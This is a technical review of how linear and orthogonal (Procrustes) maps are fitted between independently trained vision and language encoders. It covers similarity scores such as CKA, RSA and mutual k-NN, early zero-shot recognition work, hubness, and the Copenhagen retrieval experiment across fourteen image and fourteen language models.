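# Linear mappings between independently trained vision and language encoders

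## Image and text encoders, and how a linear map between them is fitted and scored

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list, called a vector or embedding, usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Similar inputs tend to get vectors that are close together. A unimodal encoder is trained on a single kind of data, such as only images or only text. In the experiments described here, researchers take a unimodal image encoder and a unimodal text encoder and look for a linear map, a single matrix, that converts image vectors into vectors in the text encoder's space, so that the vector for a photograph of a dog is close to the vector for the word "dog".

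A working map lets people search pictures by typing words, or sort them by class name, using an image encoder trained without captions. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) call this a language interface in *From Pairwise to Collective*. Such maps are also of theoretical interest. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) argue that if the two encoders learned from independent data, they have only the world in common, so any likeness between their spaces must come from it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, went further and proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow. Researchers disagree about how much of this holds up, largely because they disagree about how to fit and score the map.

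### Coordinates and concept vectors

The individual coordinates of an image vector do not correspond to those of a text vector. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) points out that when a network's initial random weights have no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of its internal coordinates leaves the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. The training objective therefore does not determine where the axes point, and even two copies of one network trained on the same pictures end up with different coordinates if they start from different random weights. An image encoder and a text encoder also take different inputs, and their vectors often have different numbers of coordinates.

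A change of axes preserves the relations between items, such as how far the dog vector lies from the wolf vector and how far both lie from the truck vector. Huh and colleagues therefore describe a representation by its kernel, the inner product ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩ for every two inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, where f is the encoder. For n items, these inner products form an n-by-n table called the Gram matrix.

Many of the experiments compare concepts rather than single pictures. A concept vector is the average of an encoder's vectors over many images of a thing, or over many sentences containing its name. Li and colleagues passed all the available images of an ImageNet class through an image encoder and averaged the results. For text, they used sentences from English Wikipedia, because language models learn from running text and may behave unpredictably on an isolated word. They kept only the vectors at the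 position of the concept's name in each sentence and averaged across sentences. For BERT models, which process a sentence in both directions, they averaged over all the word pieces in the name. For models that process text from left to right, they used the last piece, because only its vector can reflect the whole name.

Averaging over a concept removes image details such as the pose of a particular dog, and it gives a word like "crane" one vector somewhere between the bird and the machine. Other experiments instead match individual photographs with individual captions, which is harder because the map must then account for everything that distinguishes one picture of a dog from another.

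### Two meanings of "without paired training"

Paired data are images together with the words or captions known to describe them. "Without paired training" can mean that neither encoder was trained on such pairs, or that the researchers fitted the map between the encoders without them. Li and colleagues met only the first condition, because they fitted their map on a dictionary of known image-word pairs. They reported that the pair-free algorithms they tried had failed. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, met both conditions. They used unimodal encoders and fitted the map on images and captions without being given the matches between them.

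CLIP's image and text encoders are trained jointly rather than independently, using image-caption pairs, so that images and their captions land in a common space. The version that Schnaus and colleagues use as a reference was trained on 400 million pairs. Any structure the two encoders share there is a result of this joint training, so Li and colleagues left CLIP out of their main results and reported it in an appendix. Huh and colleagues plotted CLIP beside image-only encoders. CLIP matched language models more closely than the image-only encoders did, but the match weakened after CLIP was trained further on ImageNet classification.

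*Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues, 2023) fits a linear map from ordinary image encoders into CLIP's image space, using only images that both encoders have processed. It then compares the mapped images with the output of CLIP's text encoder. The fit uses no captions, but the link to language comes entirely from the image-caption pairs CLIP was trained on. The result shows that image encoders resemble one another, but leaves open whether an image encoder resembles a text encoder trained without images.

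Some image encoders in this literature learned to sort photographs into named ImageNet categories, which slightly blurs the distinction between training with and without language. The network receives only category numbers, but people defined the categories with words in mind. Li and colleagues suspect that this weakly biases ResNet, a classifier, so they regard masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden patches of a picture, as stronger evidence.

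### Fitting the map with known pairs

Suppose that n concepts have known partners. Stack the image vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the text vectors as the rows of Y, in the same order, and subtract from each column its mean. A linear map W turns X into XW, and ordinary least squares picks the W that minimises

‖XW − Y‖²,

the sum of all squared errors. The solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. Moayeri and colleagues fitted their maps by this criterion, with a constant offset added, and judged them by R², the fraction of the variance in the target vectors that the mapped vectors account for.

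The inverse of XᵀX exists only if there are at least as many linearly independent image vectors as there are coordinates in each vector. With fewer, infinitely many matrices fit equally well. Ridge regression selects one by adding a penalty λ‖W‖² on large entries, which gives W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. The penalty also stabilizes the fit when there are barely enough pairs.

An unconstrained linear map can fit image and text vectors that are unrelated. Given 1,000 linearly independent image vectors with 1,000 or more coordinates, some matrix W maps them exactly to any 1,000 text vectors, even in shuffled order. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any similarity score unaffected by invertible linear transformations of one representation must give the same value for all representations with at least as many dimensions as items. Even with more items than coordinates, unrelated data yield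 an R² of about d/n on the fitted pairs, where d is the number of coordinates in an image vector and n is the number of pairs. Researchers therefore fit the map on some pairs and test it on others.

The alternative is to restrict the map. An orthogonal map Q, one with QᵀQ = I, can only rotate or reflect, so it leaves every distance and angle as it was. Finding the Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖² is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, named after the bandit of Greek myth who made his guests fit the bed. Expanding the square gives

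‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY),

and since Q appears only in the last term, the task is to make that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ a diagonal matrix of non-negative singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The trace then equals the sum of σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQᵀU is itself orthogonal. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum peaks when Z is the identity, and that happens at

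Q = UVᵀ.

The Procrustes fit is computed with one singular value decomposition and requires no search or tuning. When it is not known which images and texts match, Wasserstein Procrustes alternates between guessing the matches and repeating this fit.

A rotation requires two spaces of equal dimension, but image and language encoders rarely have the same dimension. Li and colleagues shrink the larger space by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most and drops the rest. Image encoders lose almost no variance this way. The first 768 directions of ResNet152, for example, hold 99.7 percent of its variance. Language models spread their variance over more directions. Reducing OPT-30B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, to the 1,280 dimensions of the largest masked autoencoder keeps only 75.5 percent of the variance among its word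 vectors. Schnaus and colleagues avoid this reduction by using a semi-orthogonal matrix, a rectangular matrix that places the smaller space inside the larger one without changing distances or angles. The same singular value decomposition still gives the solution.

### When an exact rotation exists

If Y = XQ for some orthogonal Q, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the two Gram matrices are identical. The converse also holds. The singular value decomposition gives X = PSAᵀ, with P and A orthogonal and S diagonal. The Gram matrix depends only on P and S, so if Y has the same Gram matrix, then Y = PSBᵀ for some orthogonal B, and Q = ABᵀ maps X onto Y. An exact orthogonal map between two spaces of equal dimension therefore exists if and only if all inner products between items agree, in which case all lengths, angles and distances agree too.

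Real encoders never meet this condition exactly. The error left after the Procrustes fit, ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …), measures how far they are from meeting it. Rotations are preferred for measuring how much structure two spaces share because a rotation cannot create agreement between distances that was not already there.

An unconstrained linear map can double one direction, shrink another and flatten a third to zero, so it can succeed between spaces whose distances disagree badly. Success on held-out items shows that the text vectors, or the part of them that matters for the test, can be computed from the image vectors by weighted sums. This is a real finding, but a weaker one than showing that the distances agree. Kornblith and colleagues add that the information about scale that such a test ignores is meaningful, since networks trained from different random starts agree on which directions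 have large variance.

A Gram matrix can also be computed from one encoder alone, and the pair-free methods depend on this. Only the order of the rows is unknown, so one can look for the reordering of one matrix that makes it most like the other.

### A worked example in the plane

In this example with invented numbers, both encoders produce vectors with two coordinates. The map is fitted on three concepts, apple, banana and truck, leaving out lemon. The three image vectors already average to zero, as do the three text vectors.

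| Concept | Image vector | Word vector | Image after rotation | Image after free linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (3, 1) | (0, 4) | (−1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| banana | (1, 3) | (−4, 0) | (−3, 1) | (−4, 0) |
| truck | (−4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) | (4, −4) |
| lemon (held out) | (2, 4) | (−3, 3) | (−4, 2) | (−5, 1) |

For the three fitted concepts, XᵀY has the rows (−20, 28) and (−28, 20). Its singular values are 48 and 8, and UVᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a counterclockwise quarter-turn that sends (a, b) to (−b, a). This maps the image vector for truck exactly onto its word vector. Apple and banana each miss by √2, about 1.41, and no rotation could do better overall, because the Gram matrices differ. The inner product of apple and banana is 6 for the image vectors and 0 for the word vectors.

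The quarter-turn maps the lemon picture to (−4, 2). That point is 1.41 from the word "lemon", 2 from "banana", 4.47 from "apple" and 10 from "truck", so the nearest word is the correct one.

Least squares without the restriction finds the matrix with rows (0.5, 1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), which maps all three fitted words exactly. This matrix applies a twofold stretch along the line from banana to apple, then the same quarter-turn. The stretch removes the error for the two fruits in the fit, but it moves the lemon to (−5, 1), which is 1.41 from "banana" and 2.83 from "lemon", so the map picks the wrong word. With thousands of pairs, unrestricted least squares could do better than the restricted fit, since a stretch that reflects a real difference between the two spaces would also help on new concepts.

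### Scores that need a fitted map

Reading off the nearest word leads directly to precision at k. Map each of m held-out images, rank all N candidate words by distance, and count how often the correct word is among the first k:

P@k = (1/m) × (number of images whose correct word ranks k or better).

In the example, the rotation has a P@1 of 100 percent on lemon, while the free map has a P@1 of 0 and a P@2 of 100 percent. Random guessing gives an expected P@k of k/N when each image has one correct word among N candidates. If a class has several accepted names, the chance of a hit rises in proportion to the number of names. In Li and colleagues' test with 79,059 candidate words, P@1 for random retrieval was still only 0.0015 percent.

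FOSCTTM, short for "fraction of samples closer than the true match", uses the whole ranking. For each mapped image, count the texts that lie closer to it than its true caption, divide by the number of other texts, and average:

FOSCTTM = (1/n) Σᵢ (texts closer to image i than its own caption) / (n − 1).

A FOSCTTM of zero is perfect and 0.5 is chance, whatever the size of the collection. CLIP reaches 0.0006 in the comparison that Schnaus and colleagues report, which in a set of 10,000 captions would put about six wrong ones ahead of the right one. Yin and colleagues count a map as failed above 0.05, a lenient threshold by the standard of retrieval. If the right caption always ranked 401st out of 40,000, the FOSCTTM would be 0.01, close to perfect, but P@100 would be zero. Li and colleagues chose P@k over rank-based scores for this reason, and the difference matters when comparing experiments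 that report only one of the two.

### Scores that need no map

CKA, RSA and mutual k-NN compare the relations among items in one space with the relations among the same items in the other. These measures require no fitting, but the pairing must still be known because row i has to represent the same item in both tables.

Centered kernel alignment, in the linear form common in this field, is the normalised overlap of two Gram matrices. Kornblith and colleagues give it, for centered X and Y, as

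CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Linear CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is unaffected by rotation or uniform rescaling. Its numerator is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY, while the Procrustes fit depends on the sum of the unsquared values, so the two measures usually move together.

CKA for apple, banana and truck is 0.97, but swapping the words for apple and banana also gives 0.97. The other four possible orders score 0.54, and the average over all six is 0.68. This procedure, called a permutation null, breaks the pairing and recomputes the score many times to estimate what unrelated data would give. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) builds a general correction on it and computes a p-value as (1 + b)/(K + 1), where b is the number of K random shuffles that score at least as high as the true order. Three concepts are too few to pass such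 a test, because about one random shuffle in six reproduces the true order.

The chance level of CKA also depends on the length of the vectors. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) quote an approximation for random matrices that reduces to d/(d + n + 1) when both matrices have n items and d coordinates. With n and d both 1,024, random matrices score about 0.5. A debiased version of CKA lowers that score to about zero, though it occasionally gives small negative values.

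Representational similarity analysis came to machine learning from neuroscience. List the dissimilarity of every pair of items in one space, do the same in the other, and take the rank correlation of the two lists:

RSA = Spearman correlation of {δ(xᵢ, xⱼ)} and {δ(yᵢ, yⱼ)} over all i < j.

Here δ is usually one minus either the correlation or the cosine of the two vectors. RSA ranges from −1 to 1. Randomly shuffling the items gives an average score of 0, because each pair is equally likely to land on any other pair, though a single shuffle can score far from 0 when there are few items. Because RSA uses ranks, only the order of the distances matters. Murphy and colleagues note that RSA, unlike CKA, can be sensitive to rotations. This happens with correlation but not with cosine, because correlation subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates, and that mean depends on the axes.

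Mutual k-NN looks only at close neighbors. For each item i, let Aᵢ be its k nearest neighbors in the image space and Bᵢ the k nearest neighbors of its partner in the text space, and average the overlap:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

A score of 1 means that every item keeps the same neighbors. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected score for independent data is k/(n − 1), whatever the length of the vectors. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same value, k/n, which is 0.0098 for ten neighbors among 1,024 items and 0.00001 for ten among a million. They correct a raw score s for chance by computing (s − k/n)/(1 − k/n), which hardly changes the score at these sizes.

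Two spaces can score well on mutual k-NN even when the distances between dissimilar items differ greatly from one space to the other. Huh and colleagues accept this deliberately, arguing that how dissimilar an orange is from Bill Gates may not matter. They first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend toward alignment between models, even within a single modality.

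## The first maps between word vectors and image features, 2013 to 2022

Researchers built the first maps from image features to word vectors to recognize categories that had no labeled training pictures, a task known as zero-shot recognition. An image classifier can name only the categories in its training set, and labeled pictures of rare categories are hard to collect, while text that mentions them is plentiful. A map fitted on familiar categories may place a picture of something new near the word vector for its name. Earlier attempts at the task mostly described new categories with hand-chosen attributes, whereas word vectors are learned from raw text.

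### Zero-shot recognition

In *Zero-Shot Learning Through Cross-Modal Transfer*, Socher, Ganjoo and colleagues (2013) mapped image features to word vectors using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They represented each photograph by 12,800 features learned without labels, and each class name by a 50-dimensional word vector trained on Wikipedia text. They set two classes aside and used least squares to fit a matrix that mapped the features of each photograph in the other eight classes to the vector for its class name. The January 2013 version of the paper used this single matrix, although a textbook, *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), describes the map as a two-layer network. The image features and word vectors were both learned without image-word pairs, so the experiment already joined two unimodal encoders.

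When the program only had to choose between the two missing classes, it was right more than 80 percent of the time for pairs such as cat and truck, but did little better than guessing for cat and dog. Least squares maps every picture to a weighted sum of the word vectors used in the fit, and here there were only eight distinct vectors. If "dog" is one of them, a cat picture gets a large weight on it and lands near "cat", because the two words have similar vectors. None of the other eight classes has a word vector that helps separate cats from dogs when both are missing.

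The task became much harder when all ten classes were possible answers. Socher and colleagues added a detector that flagged pictures mapped far from the known classes. When the detector was set so that accuracy on the known classes was 70 percent, accuracy on the new ones was between 15 and 30 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

Frome, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *DeViSE*, took the idea from eight known classes to 1,000. Their image encoder was an ImageNet classifier with its last layer removed, and their word vectors came from a skip-gram model, which learns by predicting the words around each word, trained on 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia. A matrix M carried the 4,096 image features v into the word space. Instead of squared error they used a rank loss, which adds

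max(0, 0.1 − t·Mv + t′·Mv)

for a wrong label t′ when the right label is t. The loss is zero once the mapped picture matches the right label better than the wrong one by a margin of 0.1. Squared error gave about half the accuracy. Frome and colleagues attribute this to the fact that squared error pulls a picture toward its own label but ignores wrong labels that lie even closer. Late in training they also adjusted the image network itself, which typically added one to three percentage points, so their scores do not come from a linear map alone.

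They also ran a version with random vectors in place of the word vectors. Its first guess was correct 52.4 percent of the time on new pictures of the 1,000 known categories, against 53.2 percent with real word vectors of the same length. Success on known categories is therefore almost no evidence of shared structure, because a map can learn to match images to arbitrary vectors. The word vectors made more difference to the wrong guesses. With word vectors, 34.1 percent of the top 20 guesses were near the true category in ImageNet's hierarchy, against 24.8 percent with random ones. The random version also did substantially worse on unseen categories.

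In *Is this a wampimuk?*, Lazaridou, Bruni and Baroni (2014) borrowed their linear map from machine translation. Tomas Mikolov, who also worked on DeViSE, had fitted a matrix between the word vectors of two languages, and they treated pictures and words as two languages. They deliberately used simple vectors to test whether the method depended on high-quality ones. Their image vectors were counts of small visual patterns, and their word vectors were counts of nearby words in 2.7 billion words of text, both compressed to 300 dimensions. They fitted the map on 71 concepts from CIFAR-100, a collection of images in the same tiny format with 100 classes, and tested it on pictures of 19 others.

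| Experiment | Map | Candidate names | Correct at first guess | Correct in top 20 | Random first guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frome and colleagues, categories close to the training set | linear, rank loss | 1,589 | 6.0% | 36.4% | 0.06% |
| Frome and colleagues, all new categories | linear, rank loss | 20,841 | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.005% |
| Lazaridou and colleagues | linear, least squares | 90 | 2.4% | 55.0% | 1.1% |
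| Lazaridou and colleagues | neural network | 90 | 3.9% | 58.2% | 1.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable because Lazaridou and colleagues kept the 71 training concepts among the possible answers, while the DeViSE figures above exclude the training labels. When Frome and colleagues included their 1,000 training labels, first-guess accuracy on the closest categories fell from 6.0 to 0.8 percent, because the model tended to map images of new categories close to training labels.

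Lazaridou and colleagues' linear map rarely found the exact word, but it put the right word in the top 20 far more often than the 22 percent expected by chance. A second test, on about 9,500 concepts from tagged web pictures, used only the neural network. The nearest words to the unseen concept "tiger" were "cat", "microchip", "kitten", "vet" and "pet". The correct word came first for 0.8 percent of concepts and was in the top 50 for 30.9 percent, against 0.01 and 0.5 percent by chance. Simple counts were evidently enough to match broad topics, but not to distinguish one animal or kitchen appliance from similar ones.

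### Hubs

Some of the errors came from the search for the nearest word. In *Improving Zero-Shot Learning by Mitigating the Hubness Problem*, Dinu and Baroni (2015) found that the neighborhoods of mapped items were full of hubs, vectors that lie near a large share of all items. A hub pushes the correct word down the list for many pictures. Hubs also occur in other high-dimensional data, where Miloš Radovanović and colleagues described them as "popular nearest neighbors" in 2010.

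Least squares makes the problem worse by shrinking the mapped vectors. On centered data, their total squared length is only R² times that of the target word vectors. With an R² of 0.3, the mapped pictures keep 30 percent of the squared spread and crowd toward the middle of the word space, so the few words near the middle are the closest ones to many pictures. The ridge penalty shrinks the mapped vectors further.

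Dinu and Baroni's correction takes into account how close each candidate word is to many mapped items, not just the one being matched. A simple version subtracts a word's average similarity to all the mapped items from its similarity to the item being matched. Suppose "object" has a similarity of 0.64 to every mapped picture, while "dog" has 0.60 to a dog picture and 0.30 on average. An uncorrected search labels the dog picture "object", but after subtraction "object" scores 0 and "dog" scores 0.30, so the search returns "dog". Dinu and Baroni report consistent improvements in translation, image labeling and image retrieval.

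Shigeto, Suzuki and colleagues (2015), in *Ridge Regression, Hubness, and Zero-Shot Learning*, reversed the direction of the map, mapping words into the image space and finding the mapped word nearest to each picture. This shrinks the spread of the words instead of the pictures. They proved that this reduces hubness for a simple model of the data, and they found fewer hubs and higher accuracy in image labeling and bilingual word matching. A Procrustes rotation also avoids the shrinkage, but it cannot remove hubs that were already in the word space. A low retrieval score can therefore be partly due to hubs, and two experiments that correct for hubs differently may get different scores from equally similar spaces.

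### Neighborhoods after mapping

Collell and Moens (2018), in *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, asked whether mapped vectors take on the neighborhoods of the target space or keep those of the original space. Their measure, nearest neighbor overlap, is the same as mutual k-NN. They used it with ten neighbors to compare the mapped vectors with the original vectors and with their targets.

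Their largest word-level test covered 9,251 ImageNet words, using image vectors from ResNet and text-trained word vectors from GloVe. On held-out words, the linearly mapped image vectors shared 68.1 percent of their neighbors with the original image vectors and only 26.2 percent with the word vectors. A neural network with one hidden layer gave 62.2 and 27.3 percent. Adding layers mostly reduced the overlap with the input and did little to increase the overlap with the target. Mapped vectors also shared more neighbors with the input than with the target in tests on captioned photographs and Wikipedia articles, and when mapping from text to images.

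Collell and Moens then replaced the fitted maps with random ones and checked how well distances between mapped vectors agreed with people's ratings of how similar two words are. On one large set of ratings, the correlation for GloVe vectors was 0.801 before a random linear map and 0.798 after it. This is expected, because random projections into many dimensions roughly preserve angles. Sensible neighborhoods among mapped pictures can therefore come entirely from the image encoder.

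An overlap of 26.2 percent is still far above chance. Each test fold held about 1,850 words, and two unrelated spaces of that size would share about 0.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbors. Mapping the vectors also always increased the share of neighbors they had in common with the target.

The experiment shows that retrieval can succeed without agreement between neighborhoods. Retrieval succeeds if a picture lands closer to its own word than to any other. If the words are well spaced and the errors are small, this can happen for every picture even though the order of its other neighbors still follows the image space. A high retrieval score may therefore reflect a good match between broad regions, such as animals and vehicles, even if the arrangements inside each region differ.

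Collell and Moens want a map that produces good text vectors, so they consider it a defect when the mapped vectors keep the input's neighborhoods. This is less of a problem for measuring shared structure. A rotation preserves neighborhoods, so the mapped image vectors' neighborhoods overlap with those of the word vectors exactly as much as they did before the fit, whereas a flexible map can increase the overlap by learning from the training pairs.

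### From recognition to what text-only models learn

By 2021 researchers had started to use these methods to study what a model can learn about the world from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had discussed in 2020 whether meaning can be learned from the form of language without any contact with what the language refers to. Color is a convenient test because researchers have a standard measure of how different two colors look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared color words in text-only models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space that models human perception, with distance corresponding to perceived difference. They did not use an image encoder.

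They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 color chips, and placed each of the 18 most common color words at the average position of the chips given that name. To get a text vector for each word, they put it into the same sentence templates with different objects and averaged the results. They then ran RSA, using Kendall's rank correlation instead of Spearman's. The best layer of BERT reached 0.24, and the correlations were no longer significant when the color positions were shuffled. FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors, reached 0.23, which shows that much of the color structure was available without a large language model. Smaller versions of BERT scored lower, and the smallest one tested reached 0.077. Words that often occur in set phrases, such as "red" in "Red Army", tended to match less well.

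Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from text vectors to CIELAB positions, but this evidence is weaker. They represented each chip by the average vector of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people had used each word. Their measure was the variance explained with the true colors minus the variance explained after shuffling the chips' colors. It was 0.76 for BERT's best layer, 0.72 for fastText and between 0.70 and 0.72 for plain word counts.

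These similar scores can be explained without color knowledge, because every chip's vector is a mixture of the same 18 word vectors. If those vectors are linearly independent, a matrix can send each one to the average color of its word, and a chip that people called "blue" half the time and "green" half the time will land between the two. This would also work with random word vectors. Shuffling the chips' colors breaks the link between names and colors, but it does not test whether the arrangement of the word vectors matters. The RSA result does not have this weakness, though it rests on only 18 words.

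In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) fed the output of image encoders through a single linear projection into GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They trained only the projection, using captioned pictures. On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the captions named the right animal 59 percent of the time with CLIP, 43 percent with an ImageNet classifier and 13 percent with BEIT, which had learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures. An untrained image network reached 0.4 percent. When the captions with BEIT named the wrong animal, it was usually a related one. On questions about pictures, GPT-J scored 31.7 percent with BEIT after four worked examples, below the 37.0 percent it scored with no picture. Further training BEIT to classify images greatly improved the captions, which suggests that learning named categories helped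 more than the choice of network design.

A caption is weaker evidence of matching geometry than nearest-neighbor retrieval, because a large nonlinear network sits between the map and the score. Merullo and colleagues trained the projection to make GPT-J produce the right caption, so the projection's output did not have to be near any particular word's vector. For BEIT, the projection produced 196 vectors per picture, which GPT-J could combine in any way it had learned. GPT-J can also add details missing from the image features. After writing "the beach", it may add "building a sandcastle" because the two often appear together in text. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge this problem and included the test without pictures partly to control for it. In retrieval, the only step after the map is measuring distances to a fixed list of words. Li and colleagues used that test on large language models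 in 2023.

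## The Copenhagen experiment on fourteen vision and fourteen language models, 2023 to 2024

Li and colleagues, most of them at the University of Copenhagen, wanted to test Bender and Koller's claim that a model trained only on text cannot connect words to things. They fitted a rotation from each of fourteen image encoders to each of fourteen language models, then checked how often the average picture of a new concept landed near the concept's name. With the best pair of models, the name was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidate words for 64.1 percent of new concepts, compared with 0.15 percent for random guessing.

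The experiment has two versions. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023), in *Implications of the Convergence of Language and Vision Model Geometries*, reported on twelve language models. For the version published in 2024, the group added two LLaMA-2 models and removed the concepts that the image encoders had been trained on. The 2023 version is still useful because it has fuller tables for individual models, and because a few findings changed in the 2024 version.

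### Models and concepts

The language models came from four families. The six BERT models had between 4.4 million and 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The three GPT-2 models had up to 1.5 billion, the three OPT models had up to 30 billion, and the two LLaMA-2 models had 7 and 13 billion. GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA-2 process text from left to right.

All the image encoders learned from ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Five ResNets, with 12 to 60 million parameters, learned to classify the photographs. Six SegFormers, with 3 to 81 million parameters, learned the same task and then to label the parts of a scene. Three masked autoencoders (MAE), with 86 to 632 million parameters, learned from the photographs without category labels.

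The test concepts came from ImageNet-21K. Li and colleagues kept the classes with more than 100 images and at least one name occurring five times or more in English Wikipedia. This gave 11,338 classes with 13,460 names. They then dropped any name that two classes shared, and any name that covered a more specific one already on the list. A picture of a poodle is also a picture of a dog, so keeping both names would have made the correct answer ambiguous. Finally, they removed the ImageNet-1K classes, which left 5,942 classes with 7,194 names. A class with two names supplied two image-word pairs.

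### Fitting and testing the map

The group computed an image concept vector for each class and a text concept vector for each name. For MAE, they took the image vectors from the next-to-last layer, which worked better than the last.

The largest image encoders produced vectors with 2,048 dimensions (ResNet152), 1,280 (MAE-Huge) and 512 (SegFormer-B5). OPT-30B's word vectors were longer, so PCA reduced them to match. They kept 83.6 percent of their variance at 2,048 dimensions and 60.0 percent at 512.

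The group used 70 percent of the classes to compute the Procrustes fit and the other 30 percent, about 1,780 classes, to test it. They split the data by class so that two names for the same thing could not be divided between the fitting and test sets. They did this for five random splits and averaged the scores.

To test the map, they rotated the average image vector of each held-out class into the word space and looked up the nearest words. The candidates were all 13,460 class names plus 65,599 other words from a general English list. A class counted as correct at k if any of its names was among the k nearest words. The names used to fit the map stayed on the list, so results for new concepts could be biased toward those names, as DeViSE's were toward its training labels.

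The 2023 version also corrected for hubs, using a score that Alexis Conneau and colleagues had introduced for translation in 2018:

CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y).

Here Wx is the mapped picture and y is a word. The term r(Wx) is the picture's average cosine similarity to its nearest words, and r(y) is the word's average similarity to its nearest mapped pictures. The last term lowers the scores of hubs, much like Dinu and Baroni's subtraction, but it averages only over close neighbors.

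### Retrieval scores

For the largest model in each family, Li and colleagues break P@100 down by how varied a concept's images are. Weighting their three groups by size gives these approximate overall scores:

| Image encoder | BERT-Large | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA-2 13B | OPT-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 46% | 52% | 63% | 64% |
| SegFormer-B5 | 43% | 48% | 56% | 60% |
| MAE-Huge | 37% | 43% | 52% | 56% |

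The value for ResNet152 and OPT-30B agrees with the 64.1 percent the group reports for this pair. They also write that more than two thirds of concepts were matched when ResNet152 was paired with OPT or LLaMA-2, which slightly overstates the results in their table. All their baselines, including one with shuffled word vectors, stayed below 1 percent.

The 2024 version puts P@10 at up to one in five concepts in one passage and at around a third, for ResNet152 with OPT-30B, in another. The 2023 version is similarly inconsistent, giving 10 to 20 percent in one place and three in ten in another, but its tables include P@10. For ResNet152 and OPT-30B, they list 36.6, 35.1 and 29.9 percent for concepts with low, medium and high image variety, or about 34 percent overall. A third is therefore the better figure for the best pair in the 2023 version, and probably in the 2024 version too, since P@100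 hardly changed between them.

P@1 was about 5 percent in the 2024 version. The 2023 version gives 10 percent in its text, but its tables average about 8 percent. Chance is 0.0015 percent, so even the lowest figure is more than 3,000 times chance.

All these scores are for the average of many photographs, and a single photograph would probably land near its name less often.

### How precise is a neighborhood of 100 words?

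Li and colleagues found that the 10 words nearest a mapped picture were roughly the grammatical forms and synonyms of one word, while the nearest 100 corresponded roughly to a coarse semantic class. They gave little weight to P@1 because the word nearest a picture of a car could reasonably be "car", "cars", "automobile" or "SUV", but only the listed names counted as correct.

This weakens the main result. If 100 words make up a coarse class, a P@100 of 64 percent shows that most concepts map to the right class. The two spaces could still arrange the members of each class in unrelated ways. Collell and Moens had already found that mapped images mostly keep the neighbors they had in the image space.

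The three scores allow a rough check of whether the map does more than find the right class of words. If it found the right class of 100 words but had no information about where in the class the concept belonged, the correct word would be equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. A P@100 of 64 percent would then imply a P@10 of 6.4 percent and a P@1 of 0.64 percent. The reported scores are about 33 and 5 percent, roughly five and eight times as high. Even a P@10 of 20 percent would be about three times what such a coarse map would give.

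About half of the concepts whose name is in the top 100 also have it in the top 10, so the map carries some information finer than a class of 100 words. But for about two thirds of all concepts, the name is not in the top 10, so the map is usually not accurate to the level of synonyms.

### The objection from category labels

ResNet scored highest, followed by SegFormer and then MAE. This is the reverse of the order expected from their sizes, since MAE-Huge has about ten times as many parameters as ResNet152. Li and colleagues suspect that training partly explains the order.

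A classifier such as ResNet has to produce similar outputs for photographs in the same category and different outputs for photographs in different ones. People chose these categories, which have English names. A language model also learns to tell the names apart, because people use them in different sentences. Part of the match between ResNet and a language model could therefore come from the human choice of categories, and that part would not be evidence that pictures and text independently reflect the same world. SegFormer has the same problem, because people also labeled the scenes it learned from.

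Removing the ImageNet-1K classes reduces the influence of ResNet's classification training, because no tested concept is then a category it learned to recognize. Some influence remains, since features learned by separating many dog breeds are likely to help with breeds the network was never taught.

For this reason the group regard the MAE scores as their strongest evidence. MAE-Huge reached about 56 percent with OPT-30B, compared with 64 percent for ResNet152, so most of the match does not depend on category labels. The eight-point gap does not isolate the effect of labels, because the networks also differ in design, size and vector length. ResNet152 has the longest vectors, which preserve more of the variance in the word space. But vector length cannot explain the whole ranking, because SegFormer-B5 has the shortest vectors of the three and still beat MAE-Huge.

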